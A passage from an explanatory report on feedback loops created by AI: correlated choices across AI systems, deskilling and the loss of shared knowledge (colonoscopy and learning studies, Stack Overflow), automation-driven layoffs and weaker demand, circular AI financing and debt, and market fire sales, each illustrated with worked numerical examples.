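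A reinforcing loop needs some further link. A vendor with more clients might collect more data, improve its product and attract still more clients. Hiring could also create a loop. To build a model, pymetrics used at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of good candidates. If the model's recommendations decide who joins the staff, the people it favoured become the examples for the next model, while those it rejected never get the chance to show they could do the job. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether this happened. AI judges could create a similar loop if developers keep the versions of their models that a popular judge rates highly, which might make those models more like the judge.

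Whether similar choices persist also depends on how the market responds. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose carriers. On the first day, the models' choices were as concentrated as theories of monoculture predict. After that, changes in prices, capacity and ratings determined whether the concentration lasted. For example, a popular carrier will lose customers if it raises its prices or runs out of lorries, but good ratings from its many customers could attract more. The same paper cites an experiment with games that rewarded players for choosing differently from one another. People learned to vary their choices, but language models kept choosing alike.

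## Loss of skill and shared knowledge as people rely on AI

When AI systems make the same mistakes, one system is a weak check on another, so organisations also need people who can judge the work themselves. Relying on AI may reduce that ability. People who hand a task to AI practise it less, so they lose skill and get worse at spotting the AI's errors. They then have more reason to hand over the next task.

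Suppose a doctor hands ten more cases a month to AI, and the lost practice leads her to hand over another three. This is a loop gain of 0.3, and if each further increase is 0.3 times the one before, the total levels off at about 14. Most research covers only the first half of this loop, the effect of AI use on skill. Studies rarely follow people for long enough to see whether those who lose skill then rely on AI more. AI mistakes can create a balancing loop, since a person who catches a bad answer may go back to doing the task herself.

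Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that maintained it. People who rely on AI can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. For example, a student who has AI write her first programs may never learn to program. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, so a learner who leaves those steps to AI doesn't develop it. Failure to learn is harder to notice than deskilling because there is no better past performance to compare with.

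Some loss of skill is ordinary specialisation. Once AI marks suspicious growths, an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the gut with a camera) may scan each image less closely and take more care to expose the whole lining. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They think it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is wrong or unavailable.

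### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known clinical evidence of deskilling comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland. They measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The Hospitalist reports that all 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

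The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

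Two further results could reflect a decline in doctors' performance, but each has another possible explanation. The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, but if a centre's rate was unusually high in the first three months by luck, it would also tend to fall afterwards. After the centres introduced AI, detection was only 25.3 per cent even in the colonoscopies that used it, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). Either the doctors had become less careful with AI as well as without it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

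One plausible mechanism is that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching, as Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest in a letter published alongside the letter by van de Sande and colleagues. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel lining when they had AI. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their own study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

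Yuichi Mori, one of those co-authors, also worked on a prospective trial that found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each stage. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that tracks adenoma detection but needs no laboratory test.

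| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their overall rate of finding polyps was higher after they stopped using AI than before they started, mainly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, but not for changes in the patients, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03). The experienced doctors did not benefit from AI and showed no significant decline after they stopped using it.

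The trial weakens the case for rapid deskilling but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The rate could therefore have fallen from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland, or risen to about 31 per cent. These doctors may also have been unlikely to lose skill, since they gained nothing from the AI and perhaps paid it little attention. Among the less experienced doctors, four of the seven performed almost nine tenths of the final colonoscopies, so the result is weak evidence about the other three.

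### The right comparison for unaided performance

The less experienced doctors in Norway did their final colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first ones. One might expect them to improve with that much more practice, so using AI could have weakened their skills even though their rate did not change. To find out, researchers would need to know how well the same doctors would have done by then without ever using AI.

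Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define this comparison precisely in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They call it the skilling effect:

skilling effect at time *t* = average result without AI at *t*, after using AI until then − average result without AI at *t*, having never used AI

Suppose a trainee working without AI detects growths in 30 per cent of patients. After a year of working with AI, she detects them in 34 per cent when tested without it. If she would have reached 38 per cent by practising without AI, the skilling effect is −4 percentage points, even though she improved by 4. For an experienced doctor whose skill would have stayed the same without AI, the skilling effect equals the change in unaided detection rate over the year.

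Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the skilling effect from the global effect, which compares always having AI with never having it. If nothing but the arrival of AI had changed in Poland, the skilling effect there would be 22.4 − 28.4, or −6.0 points, and the global effect 25.3 − 28.4, or −3.1 points. A trial that started only after the doctors had become used to AI would compare 25.3 with 22.4, so AI would appear to add 2.9 points. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors raise the possibility that deskilling among doctors in the control groups exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials.

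To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to always have AI, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. Researchers can then compare people who have just stopped with people who never started. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

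### Learning with AI

People can do worse when AI is taken away even if using it hasn't weakened their skills, just as people read worse without their glasses even though wearing them hasn't damaged their eyes. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the immediate difference a "tool-removal cost" and separates it from the lasting effect of earlier use. Measuring that lasting effect requires a comparison group and a delayed test on new problems.

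Most of the randomised studies that Trattner reviews found that learners with AI did worse afterwards. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers with access to AI learned less about a software library that was new to them. Liu and co-authors (2026) found that people given brief AI help with mathematics and reading gave up sooner and did worse when they worked without it straight afterwards. Both studies have a comparison group, which the colonoscopy studies lack, but neither establishes a lasting loss of skill. The programmers' result shows a failure to learn, since the library was new to them and they had no earlier skill with it to lose.

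Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, ran a similar experiment in which 124 people had to put six objects in order by following five logical rules. Everyone took a test of about eight minutes, practised for 20 minutes and then took a second test. During practice, 42 people had no AI, 43 could buy hints at a low price and 39 could buy them at a higher price. Each hint gave the correct position of one object.

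All three groups improved between the tests. The group without AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, the group with expensive hints 1.66 and the group with cheap hints 1.32. The gain with cheap hints was therefore 0.63 smaller than the gain without AI. This difference is an estimate of the skilling effect, but the evidence for it is weak (a one-sided *p*-value between 0.05 and 0.10). In the second test the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI.

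People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for a hint gained more skill, while the number of hints they bought made no detectable difference once Wu and colleagues had controlled for effort and initial ability. But people chose how hard to try, so the extra skill may reflect motivation rather than the time spent working alone. Shen and Tamkin also observed that some programmers stayed mentally engaged while using AI, and that working this way preserved their learning.

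Whether people lose skill can depend on how the AI is designed. Trattner cites an experiment in high-school mathematics in which students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse afterwards than students who had never had it. A version that guided students through the work largely prevented this harm. In another experiment, on recommending exercises, people made better decisions on their own after reading explanations that contrasted the options than after reading explanations that covered only the AI's choice. A third study found that AI helped people manage a changing situation, with no detectable gain or loss once they stopped using it.

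Long-term evidence is rarer and less certain. Strömberg and co-authors (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that after adopting AI they got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams. The students chose when to start using AI, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the marks of early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

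Experience with older tools gives some reason to doubt that AI will weaken people's skills in general. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students using calculators still had to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can plan an argument as well as write it. Pilots have used automation for decades, and their hand-flying skills have stayed largely intact, but they have become worse at keeping track of the situation and working out what has failed, which are skills people also need to supervise an AI system.

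### The knowledge that effort leaves behind

A doctor who struggles with a difficult case learns how to treat that patient, and may also discover something that helps other doctors. If AI gives her the answer, the patient may do just as well, but other doctors can miss out on what she might have discovered. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar modelled this collective loop in a 2026 working paper, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reconstructs and criticises their model.

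The model divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as the principles of pathology, is shared by everyone and accumulates slowly. Specific knowledge concerns one patient, client or investment. Each kind makes the other more useful. For example, a precise finding about one patient helps only a doctor who understands what it means. Human effort produces specific knowledge and, as a by-product, a little general knowledge, while AI supplies only specific knowledge. Even before AI arrives, people make less effort than would be best for everyone because they don't take into account the benefit to others (an externality).

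A simplified numerical version shows how this could lead to collapse. Let *G* be the stock of general knowledge and *a* the accuracy of AI, both between 0 and 1. A person who relies on AI makes decisions worth *G* × *a*. A person who works the problem out makes decisions worth *G*, but the effort costs her 0.2. She therefore makes the effort only if

*G* × (1 − *a*) > 0.2

In a simple model, a tenth of the stock of general knowledge becomes obsolete each year. If everyone makes the effort to learn, new knowledge adds 0.08 a year and the stock settles at 0.8. If nobody does, only other sources add knowledge, at 0.02 a year, and the stock settles at 0.2. When the stock is 0.8, people stop making the effort once AI accuracy passes 0.75.

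| AI accuracy | Who makes the effort | General knowledge | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Everyone | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.8, at first | Nobody | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.8, in the long run | Nobody | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 1.0, in the long run | Nobody | 0.2 | 0.20 |

When AI accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.8, everyone gains at first. But after one year without effort, each person is slightly worse off than before the improvement, and after about 17 years general knowledge falls to 0.3. Once it settles at 0.2, even perfect AI gives people only a third of the value they had with the less accurate version, because they no longer understand enough to use its answers well. No one can prevent this alone, since one person's effort barely changes the level of general knowledge.

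The example also has a tipping point. Once general knowledge has fallen to 0.2, effort has no net benefit even without AI, so switching the AI off would not bring the effort back.

In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's full model, more accurate AI first raises welfare by improving decisions, and lowers it only beyond a threshold. Kallel and El Louadi stress that the collapse happens only if general and specific knowledge depend strongly on each other and people cut their effort sharply as AI improves. If professional pride or rules kept half the people in the example working problems out for themselves, general knowledge would settle at 0.5, and those who relied on AI with an accuracy of 0.8 would get 0.40 instead of 0.16.

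The most important number in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model is how sharply people cut their effort, and they did not estimate it. The experiments with learners show that people put in less effort when AI is easy to use, but they don't show how much public knowledge the lost effort would have produced.

### Fewer public questions about programming

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and co-authors, which Kallel and El Louadi describe, found that activity fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For example, if questions fell by 40 per cent at Stack Overflow and 20 per cent at the comparison sites, Stack Overflow's activity would be 0.6/0.8,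 or 75 per cent, of the level expected from the comparison. This method accounts for changes that affected all the sites equally, but not for other changes that happened only at Stack Overflow in the same months.

Activity has continued to fall since then, so the early drop was not just a brief reaction to a new product. But the number of questions is a poor measure of knowledge. The questions programmers stopped asking may mostly be ones the site had already answered, in which case the public lost little. Programmers may also be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis, where the knowledge still exists but other people can't find it. Kallel and El Louadi regard this uncertainty as the main difficulty in interpreting the decline, and think that no measure from a single site can resolve it.

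The study covers only the link from using AI to sharing less in public. The feedback loop also requires the missing posts to make later AI systems less useful or programmers less knowledgeable, and the fall in activity is not evidence of either.

### Simulating people, models and archives

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, simulate the whole loop with five quantities that change together: the size of a public archive such as Wikipedia, its quality, the skill of AI models, the skill of people, and the number of questions people ask AI. The archive's size changes according to this equation:

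change in archive size = α_H × human skill + α_A × AI questions × share admitted − δ × archive size

The first term is what people write, the second is the AI text that gets past moderators, and the third is material that disappears or becomes obsolete. People learn from the archive and from AI, and ask AI less as their skill rises. Models learn from the archive and from users' feedback. Different settings produce very different futures:

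| Result | Contributions (α_H and α_A) | How people learn | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.5 and 0.05 | Mostly from the archive | Moderate filter on AI text |
| Collapse | 0.05 and 0.5 | Mostly from AI | Moderate filter on AI text |
| Oscillation | 0.05 and 0.5 | Overwhelmingly from AI | Weak filter, very hard tasks, and models that learn fast from feedback |

In the collapse, poor AI text lowers the quality of the archive, so people learn less from it and ask AI more, which adds more poor text. In the oscillation, people ask AI many more questions when their skill dips. The feedback improves the models for a time, but the models' answers also fill the archive, and after a delay people's skill falls again.

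Nettasinghe and Zhao report that a stricter filter on AI text prevents the collapse. However, the run with the stricter filter also used much milder contribution settings (0.25 for people and 0.30 for AI), so the filter may be only part of the reason. The tendency to decline is also partly built into the simulation, which sets the accuracy of an AI answer to the archive's quality multiplied by a number below 1. AI text is therefore always worse than the archive's average and can never raise its quality.

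Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted only three of the model's settings to data: the human contribution rate, the AI contribution rate and the rate of loss. They used Wikipedia's monthly figures for the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The estimated human rate fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the estimated AI rate rose from almost zero to 0.96. But they used page views as a stand-in for questions to AI and did not check which pages AI had written. A change in the relationship between new pages, active editors and readers would therefore look like AI writing, whatever its cause.

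The versions of the model that represent medical research and open-source software take some values from published statistics, such as an estimate that AI had helped write 13.5 per cent of biomedical papers submitted in 2024. The settings that matter most for loss of skill, which are how fast people learn from archives or AI and how fast they forget, were not measured. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, by Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), gets similar patterns of growth, balance and decline from a model with only three quantities, which it presents as a conceptual exercise with no measured values. Both simulations show that a collapse is possible under some assumptions, but they can't give its probability.

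### Who keeps finding things out

A decline in AI's accuracy could also correct itself, because bad answers give people a reason to find things out themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) develops this idea from Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about animals and people that can either learn for themselves or copy others.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth nothing. People who research a question themselves always get it right, but the effort takes away a fifth of the value, leaving 0.8. Asking AI takes no effort, but the AI has learned from what people believed in the previous round, and one fact in ten has changed since. If everyone has been doing their own research, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, so asking it is worth 0.9 and people switch to it. As fewer people do their own research, the AI gets worse, until it is right 80 per cent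 of the time and the two choices are equally good. At that point, 44 per cent of people still do their own research. Knowledge doesn't collapse, but everyone gets 0.8, the same as they would without AI.

The two models differ in how people respond when shared knowledge declines. In Rogers' model, copying becomes less reliable while finding things out firsthand works as well as before, so more people do that, which counteracts the decline. In the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people need general knowledge to make sense of what they find, so their own effort also becomes less worthwhile, and the decline can reinforce itself. Rogers' model seems to fit simple facts better, such as a shop's opening hours, and the other model seems to better fit fields like medicine, where interpreting a case takes years of shared theory.

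People can do better than either result if they check AI answers and find out for themselves only when an answer fails. Le cites simulations by Collins and co-authors (2026) in which relearning after a bad answer removed the paradox. In the example, if everyone checked, each person would get 0.98 minus the effort of a check, which is better than 0.8 as long as that effort is less than 0.18. But a person who skipped the check while everyone else did it would get 0.9, so people have a reason to keep checking only if the effort is less than 0.08. Between 0.08 and 0.18, everyone would gain if they all checked, but each person would gain by leaving it to others. Deskilling makes checking slower and harder, so the personal loop could raise the effort of checking until people stop.

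Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model implies that a regulator might raise welfare by keeping AI less accurate than it could be. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible and would rather improve aggregation, which means collecting and validating what people learn so that others can use it. For example, a company could publish tested solutions that its programmers reached in private chats. If better aggregation raised the yearly addition in the numerical example from 0.08 to 0.10, general knowledge would settle at 1 instead of 0.8, and people would keep making the effort until AI accuracy passed 0.8 instead of 0.75. The collapse would still happen later if AI kept improving.

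Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model leaves out two other sources of knowledge. People may spend the time that AI saves on harder problems and share what they learn. If they did this systematically, the model's central mechanism would fail. AI may also produce general knowledge, which the model assumes it cannot do. If AI systems added 0.06 a year in the example, general knowledge would stay at 0.8 without any human effort, and people using AI with an accuracy of 0.8 would get 0.64 permanently, more than the 0.60 they had when everyone worked problems out themselves. But those additions would have to be correct, and if people checked them, some would still need the skill to do so.

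## Layoffs, consumer demand and AI investment

When a firm gives work to AI, the people who did it may lose their wages as well as their skills. Those who lose wages spend less on other firms' products. If this happens to enough people, sales fall and firms look for savings, which leads some to replace more workers with AI. With a loop gain of 0.4, for example, each layoff directly leads to an average of 0.4 more, so 1,000 initial layoffs would grow to a total of about 1,667.

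Most of this loop also operates in an ordinary recession. The last step, in which weak sales lead firms to automate more, is the distinctive one. It is also the least certain, because firms with falling sales may postpone spending on new systems. AI investment also affects demand, since companies that build data centres pay for labour and equipment, and this investment has its own feedback loop.

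### Why firms might replace too many workers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms that can see demand falling would not limit layoffs. In their basic model, identical firms simultaneously choose, only once, what share of their workers to replace with AI. Wages are fixed, AI produces as much as the workers it replaces, and the firms' owners spend nothing on the firms' products. Every firm knows how layoffs affect demand.

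Suppose five firms share a market equally. A worker at one of them earns 25 and AI can do her job for 15, so replacing her saves 10. She spends 80 per cent of her income on the firms' products, and after losing her job she recovers a quarter of her lost wages from benefits or new work. Demand therefore falls by 0.8 × 0.75 × 25, or 15. The firm that lays her off loses only 3 of this, for a net gain of 7. The other four lose 12 between them, so the firms as a group are 5 worse off. Each firm faces the same choice, so they all replace their workers and end up with lower profits.

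In the full model, each further task is harder to automate than the last. Write *s* for the saving per worker, ℓ for the lost demand, *N* for the number of firms and *k* for how quickly the difficulty rises. Each firm automates a share of its work equal to

(*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k*

while the share that would give the firms the highest combined profit is

(*s* − ℓ) / *k*

as long as both lie between 0 and 1. A monopolist bears all the lost demand, so the two shares are the same, and the gap widens as the number of firms grows. With one set of illustrative values, firms in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

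The firms in the example lose as a group only because AI is not much cheaper than workers. If AI cost 5 instead of 15, replacing a worker would save 20 and the firms together would gain 5, although the workers would still lose.

The losses are also in money, not goods. Firms in the basic model make and sell as much as before, because the price falls until buyers take everything. People who keep their incomes can therefore buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar limit. When they let AI raise output, their measure of welfare understates what consumers gain from lower prices. The model also leaves out spending by the AI company that receives the 15, and by its staff and suppliers.

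The trap is an externality, not a feedback loop. In the basic model, a firm's best choice does not depend on how much its rivals automate, so one firm's layoffs give the others no further reason to automate. The model therefore explains why firms might not hold back from automating, but not why layoffs would speed up.

### Six policies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether each of six policies closes the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly.

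| Policy | Effect on the gap | In the five-firm example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that restores lost income | Narrows it | If workers recover half their wages instead of a quarter, the firms together break even |
| Universal basic income | None | A firm still gains 7 by replacing a worker |
| Tax on profits | None | A 20 per cent tax cuts the gain from 7 to 5.6 |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Narrows it | Even if workers get all the profits, replacing one of them still raises a firm's profit by 3 |
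| Agreements between firms | Narrows it at most | Three firms acting together bear 9 of the lost demand, so they still gain 1 |
| Tax on each automated task | Closes it | A tax of 12 turns the gain of 7 into a loss of 5 |

An agreement between all five firms would also close the gap, but each firm could gain 7 per worker by breaking it, and its rivals would struggle to detect the breach. A basic income would protect people's living standards without changing the incentive to automate, because everyone would receive it whether or not they had lost their job. Payments only to displaced workers would narrow the gap, as would retraining.

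The case for the automation tax depends on how much income displaced workers recover. If they moved to better-paid jobs, layoffs would add to demand, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers displaced in the past earned much less for a long time afterward. A tax authority would have to find out which tasks each firm had automated, and a tax in one country could push the use of AI abroad. Because the model gives little weight to lower prices, a tax set by its formula might also block automation that benefits consumers.

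### When layoffs could cause more layoffs

The link from weak sales back to automation appears in a second model, which Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, calls a stress test and not a forecast. It follows the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers:

change in labour share = new work − direct replacement by AI − β × demand shortfall

The shortfall is the gap between the demand firms expected and the demand they got, as a share of what they expected. The number β measures how strongly firms respond to it by automating. Chen describes three regimes:

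- New work appears at least as fast as AI replaces workers, and the labour share holds steady or rises.
- AI replaces workers faster than new work appears, but slowly enough for the labour share to settle at a lower level.
- AI improves so fast that the shortfall causes further replacement, and the labour share heads towards zero unless the government intervenes.

The economy enters the third regime when the yearly growth rate of AI capability passes a tipping point:

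*g*\* = *f* × (1 − β*c*)/(β*c*) × (1 + ρ/(*df*))

Here *c* is the share of wages that people spend, *f* is how strongly growth in AI capability leads to replacement, *d* is the share of automatable tasks that firms actually automate, and ρ is the rate at which new work appears. More new work raises the tipping point, while a stronger response to weak sales lowers it.

Some of the values come from data or earlier research, but Chen had to choose several of the most important ones.

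| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share at the start | 56 per cent | US official statistics |
| Share of wages spent | 85 per cent | Earlier research |
| Share of capital income spent | 15 per cent | Assumed, though research suggests 30 to 40 per cent |
| Replacement response (*f*) | 0.15 | An earlier study by the economist Daron Acemoglu |
| Growth of AI capability | 0.05, 0.20 or 0.40 a year | Three scenarios |
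| New work (ρ) | Rises with AI capability | Set to roughly balance replacement when growth is 0.05 |
| Response to weak sales (β) | 0.30 | Set to match the speed of past falls in the labour share |

With these values and no new work, the formula gives a tipping point of about 0.44, and new work raises it further. Yet Chen describes the simulation with growth of 0.40 as explosive. The tipping point is also very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.15 raises the tipping point to about 1.03, while increasing β to 0.50 lowers it to about 0.20. Matching past declines in the labour share is a weak way to estimate β, because globalisation and the rise of dominant firms also contributed to those declines.

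A more basic problem with the proof is that, in its equation for small departures from a steady state, a higher β makes the labour share return to that state faster, as in a balancing loop. The feedback also depends on firms being surprised, because a fall in demand they expected creates no shortfall. Firms in the layoff trap model foresee everything, so the two models do not combine easily into a single loop.

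Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with varied settings. In the median run, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14 per cent of runs demand fell short by more than 30 per cent. This figure depends on the ranges Chen chose for the settings, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

### What could hold the loop back

Lower prices are one balancing force. If a worker's pay falls by 5 per cent while prices fall by 8 per cent, she can buy about 3 per cent more than before. The benefit is smaller if firms keep the cost savings from AI as profit, or if she spends most of her money on housing and health care that AI does not make cheaper. Debt also reduces the benefit. If a fixed mortgage payment takes 30 per cent of her original pay, the rest of her pay buys only about 1 per cent more than it did before.

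Chen cites research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo which found that new kinds of work have roughly offset automation over long periods. Chen suggests that AI could break this pattern, because it improves quickly and automates the cognitive work in which new tasks have most often appeared. Acemoglu estimates that AI will have a modest effect, at 0.7 to 1.6 per cent of GDP over a decade, and Chen's model gives a similarly mild result when adoption is gradual and β is small.

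Spending by owners can deepen or offset the fall in demand caused by layoffs. In the five-firm example, when AI costs 15, layoffs reduce total profits. Owners who spend half their profits on the firms' products then have less to spend, and the joint loss per worker rises from 5 to 10. When AI costs 5, profits rise, and owners who spent three quarters of them would replace all the lost demand. Owners can also invest their profits, which pays chip makers as well as the wages of builders and electricians. Neither model represents this investment in detail.

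Governments and central banks can support demand, but some measures take longer than others. Chen estimates that interest-rate cuts take up to six months, new transfer programmes one to three years, and retraining three to ten. Unemployment insurance responds almost automatically, although governments designed it for temporary job losses. Lower interest rates can prevent a credit crunch but cannot restore lost wages. In the simulations with AI growth of 0.20, large transfers within six months kept the labour share above 40 per cent, but with small transfers after more than two years, it fell by more than 40 per cent. Legislators might also act more slowly if workers lost political influence along with their jobs.

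### Evidence from the labour market

So far there is little sign that AI has reduced national employment. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said on 29 September that AI had not yet had a material impact on the labour market, but he urged governments and businesses to prepare for job losses (Campbell, 2026, *Barr*).

The effect may appear first in hiring. Barr (2025), in *AI And Central Banking*, cited a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which firms reported few layoffs but said that AI had led them to hire fewer people. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite, found early signs that AI was affecting entry-level workers most. Jobs that firms never create are harder to count than layoffs, so national figures could miss harm to young people. But the demand loop requires a loss of income large enough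 to reduce spending across the economy, and slower hiring for some entry-level jobs may not cause one.

Company announcements make the effect look larger. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Such statements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because a company cutting costs for other reasons may prefer to credit AI.

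Wage data are no clearer. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that each one-unit rise in a group's AI exposure score was associated with 6.5 percentage points less wage growth between 2019 and 2023. But the gap was already 3.9 points between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and the 2.7-point increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). Exposure was not significantly related to employment.

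Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have not reached the scale their argument requires, and they describe the trap as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They suggest watching for falling profits in industries where many competing firms replace workers at the same time, such as customer support. Technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. A recession could also lower both profits and jobs, so researchers would need to compare these industries with others that use less AI.

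### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Investment in AI has grown partly through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a smaller company that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If investors take the sales as a sign of strong demand, the chip maker's share price rises, making it easier to raise money for the next investment. The arrangement can work well if the start-up finds enough paying customers. If the start-up fails, the chip maker loses both the value of its stake and a customer.

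Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that chip makers and hyperscalers (the largest cloud-computing companies) have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups. In a speech on 16 November 2026, Barr said these investments were a small part of the investors' balance sheets but critical for the smaller firms.

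Borrowing has also grown quickly. The Federal Reserve found in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for data centres and other advanced computing by October (Schroeder, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, 2026), compared with $130 billion in 2023 (Habertürk, *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi*, 2026). Over the same period, such debt rose from under 6 per cent to about 31 per cent of all investment-grade borrowing (debt that rating agencies consider relatively safe) by non-financial companies. More than $1.1 trillion of publicly issued debt is now outstanding, along with private loans whose total is hard to measure.

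The largest companies have also made commitments that do not count as debt on their balance sheets. In the second quarter of 2026, seven of them had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Barr put the maximum value of these off-balance-sheet obligations above $3 trillion and expected the companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Schroeder includes debt in the $3 trillion, but the two amounts in Mint's report add up to about $3 trillion without it.

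The $3 trillion is not an estimate of likely losses. Companies receive computing capacity or electricity in return for many of the payments, and some guarantees cost money only if the resale value of chips falls. The figure also includes distant payments at their full amount, although at 5 per cent interest, $100 due in ten years is worth only about $61 today.

Barr said he was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited. According to the Federal Reserve's report, the largest firms might absorb losses and so protect the wider financial system, but their exposure could be substantially larger than their balance sheets suggest. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities. Barr regards the banks' high capital levels as protection and worries more about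 investors who bought shares with borrowed money and might have to sell quickly.

A fall in the value of AI companies would also reduce demand for other products. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes Barr's explanation that output would fall first because companies invested less, and then because people who had lost wealth spent less. According to the same speech, one balancing force is that weaker companies now pay much more to raise money. This should slow their borrowing, but some have turned to more complex asset-backed loans, which can make it harder to tell who would bear the losses.

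The demand loop and a collapse in AI investment could happen together, because AI that can replace many workers could still earn too little for its investors. Barr warned that investors could be disappointed even if AI greatly raised productivity, because the returns might come later than they expected. Competition between AI companies could also pass most of the gains to their customers as lower prices. Workers could then lose their jobs while investors lost money and data centre construction stopped supporting demand.

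## AI agents in financial markets and bank runs

Investors who bought AI shares with borrowed money may have to sell quickly when prices drop, which pushes prices down further. Economists call this a fire sale. The selling rules behind the crash of October 1987 created this loop without AI. AI agents could strengthen it by selling at the same time, and speed it up by selling without waiting for human approval.

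### The fire-sale loop

Take a fund that owns $100 million of shares and has borrowed $80 million to buy them. Its own money is $20 million, so its leverage (assets divided by own money) is 5, and its lenders allow no more. If prices fall by 1 per cent, the fund has $99 million of shares and $19 million of its own money, which supports only $95 million of shares. It must sell $4 million. The sale lowers the price again, and the loop gain is:

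loop gain = (leverage − 1) × *m*

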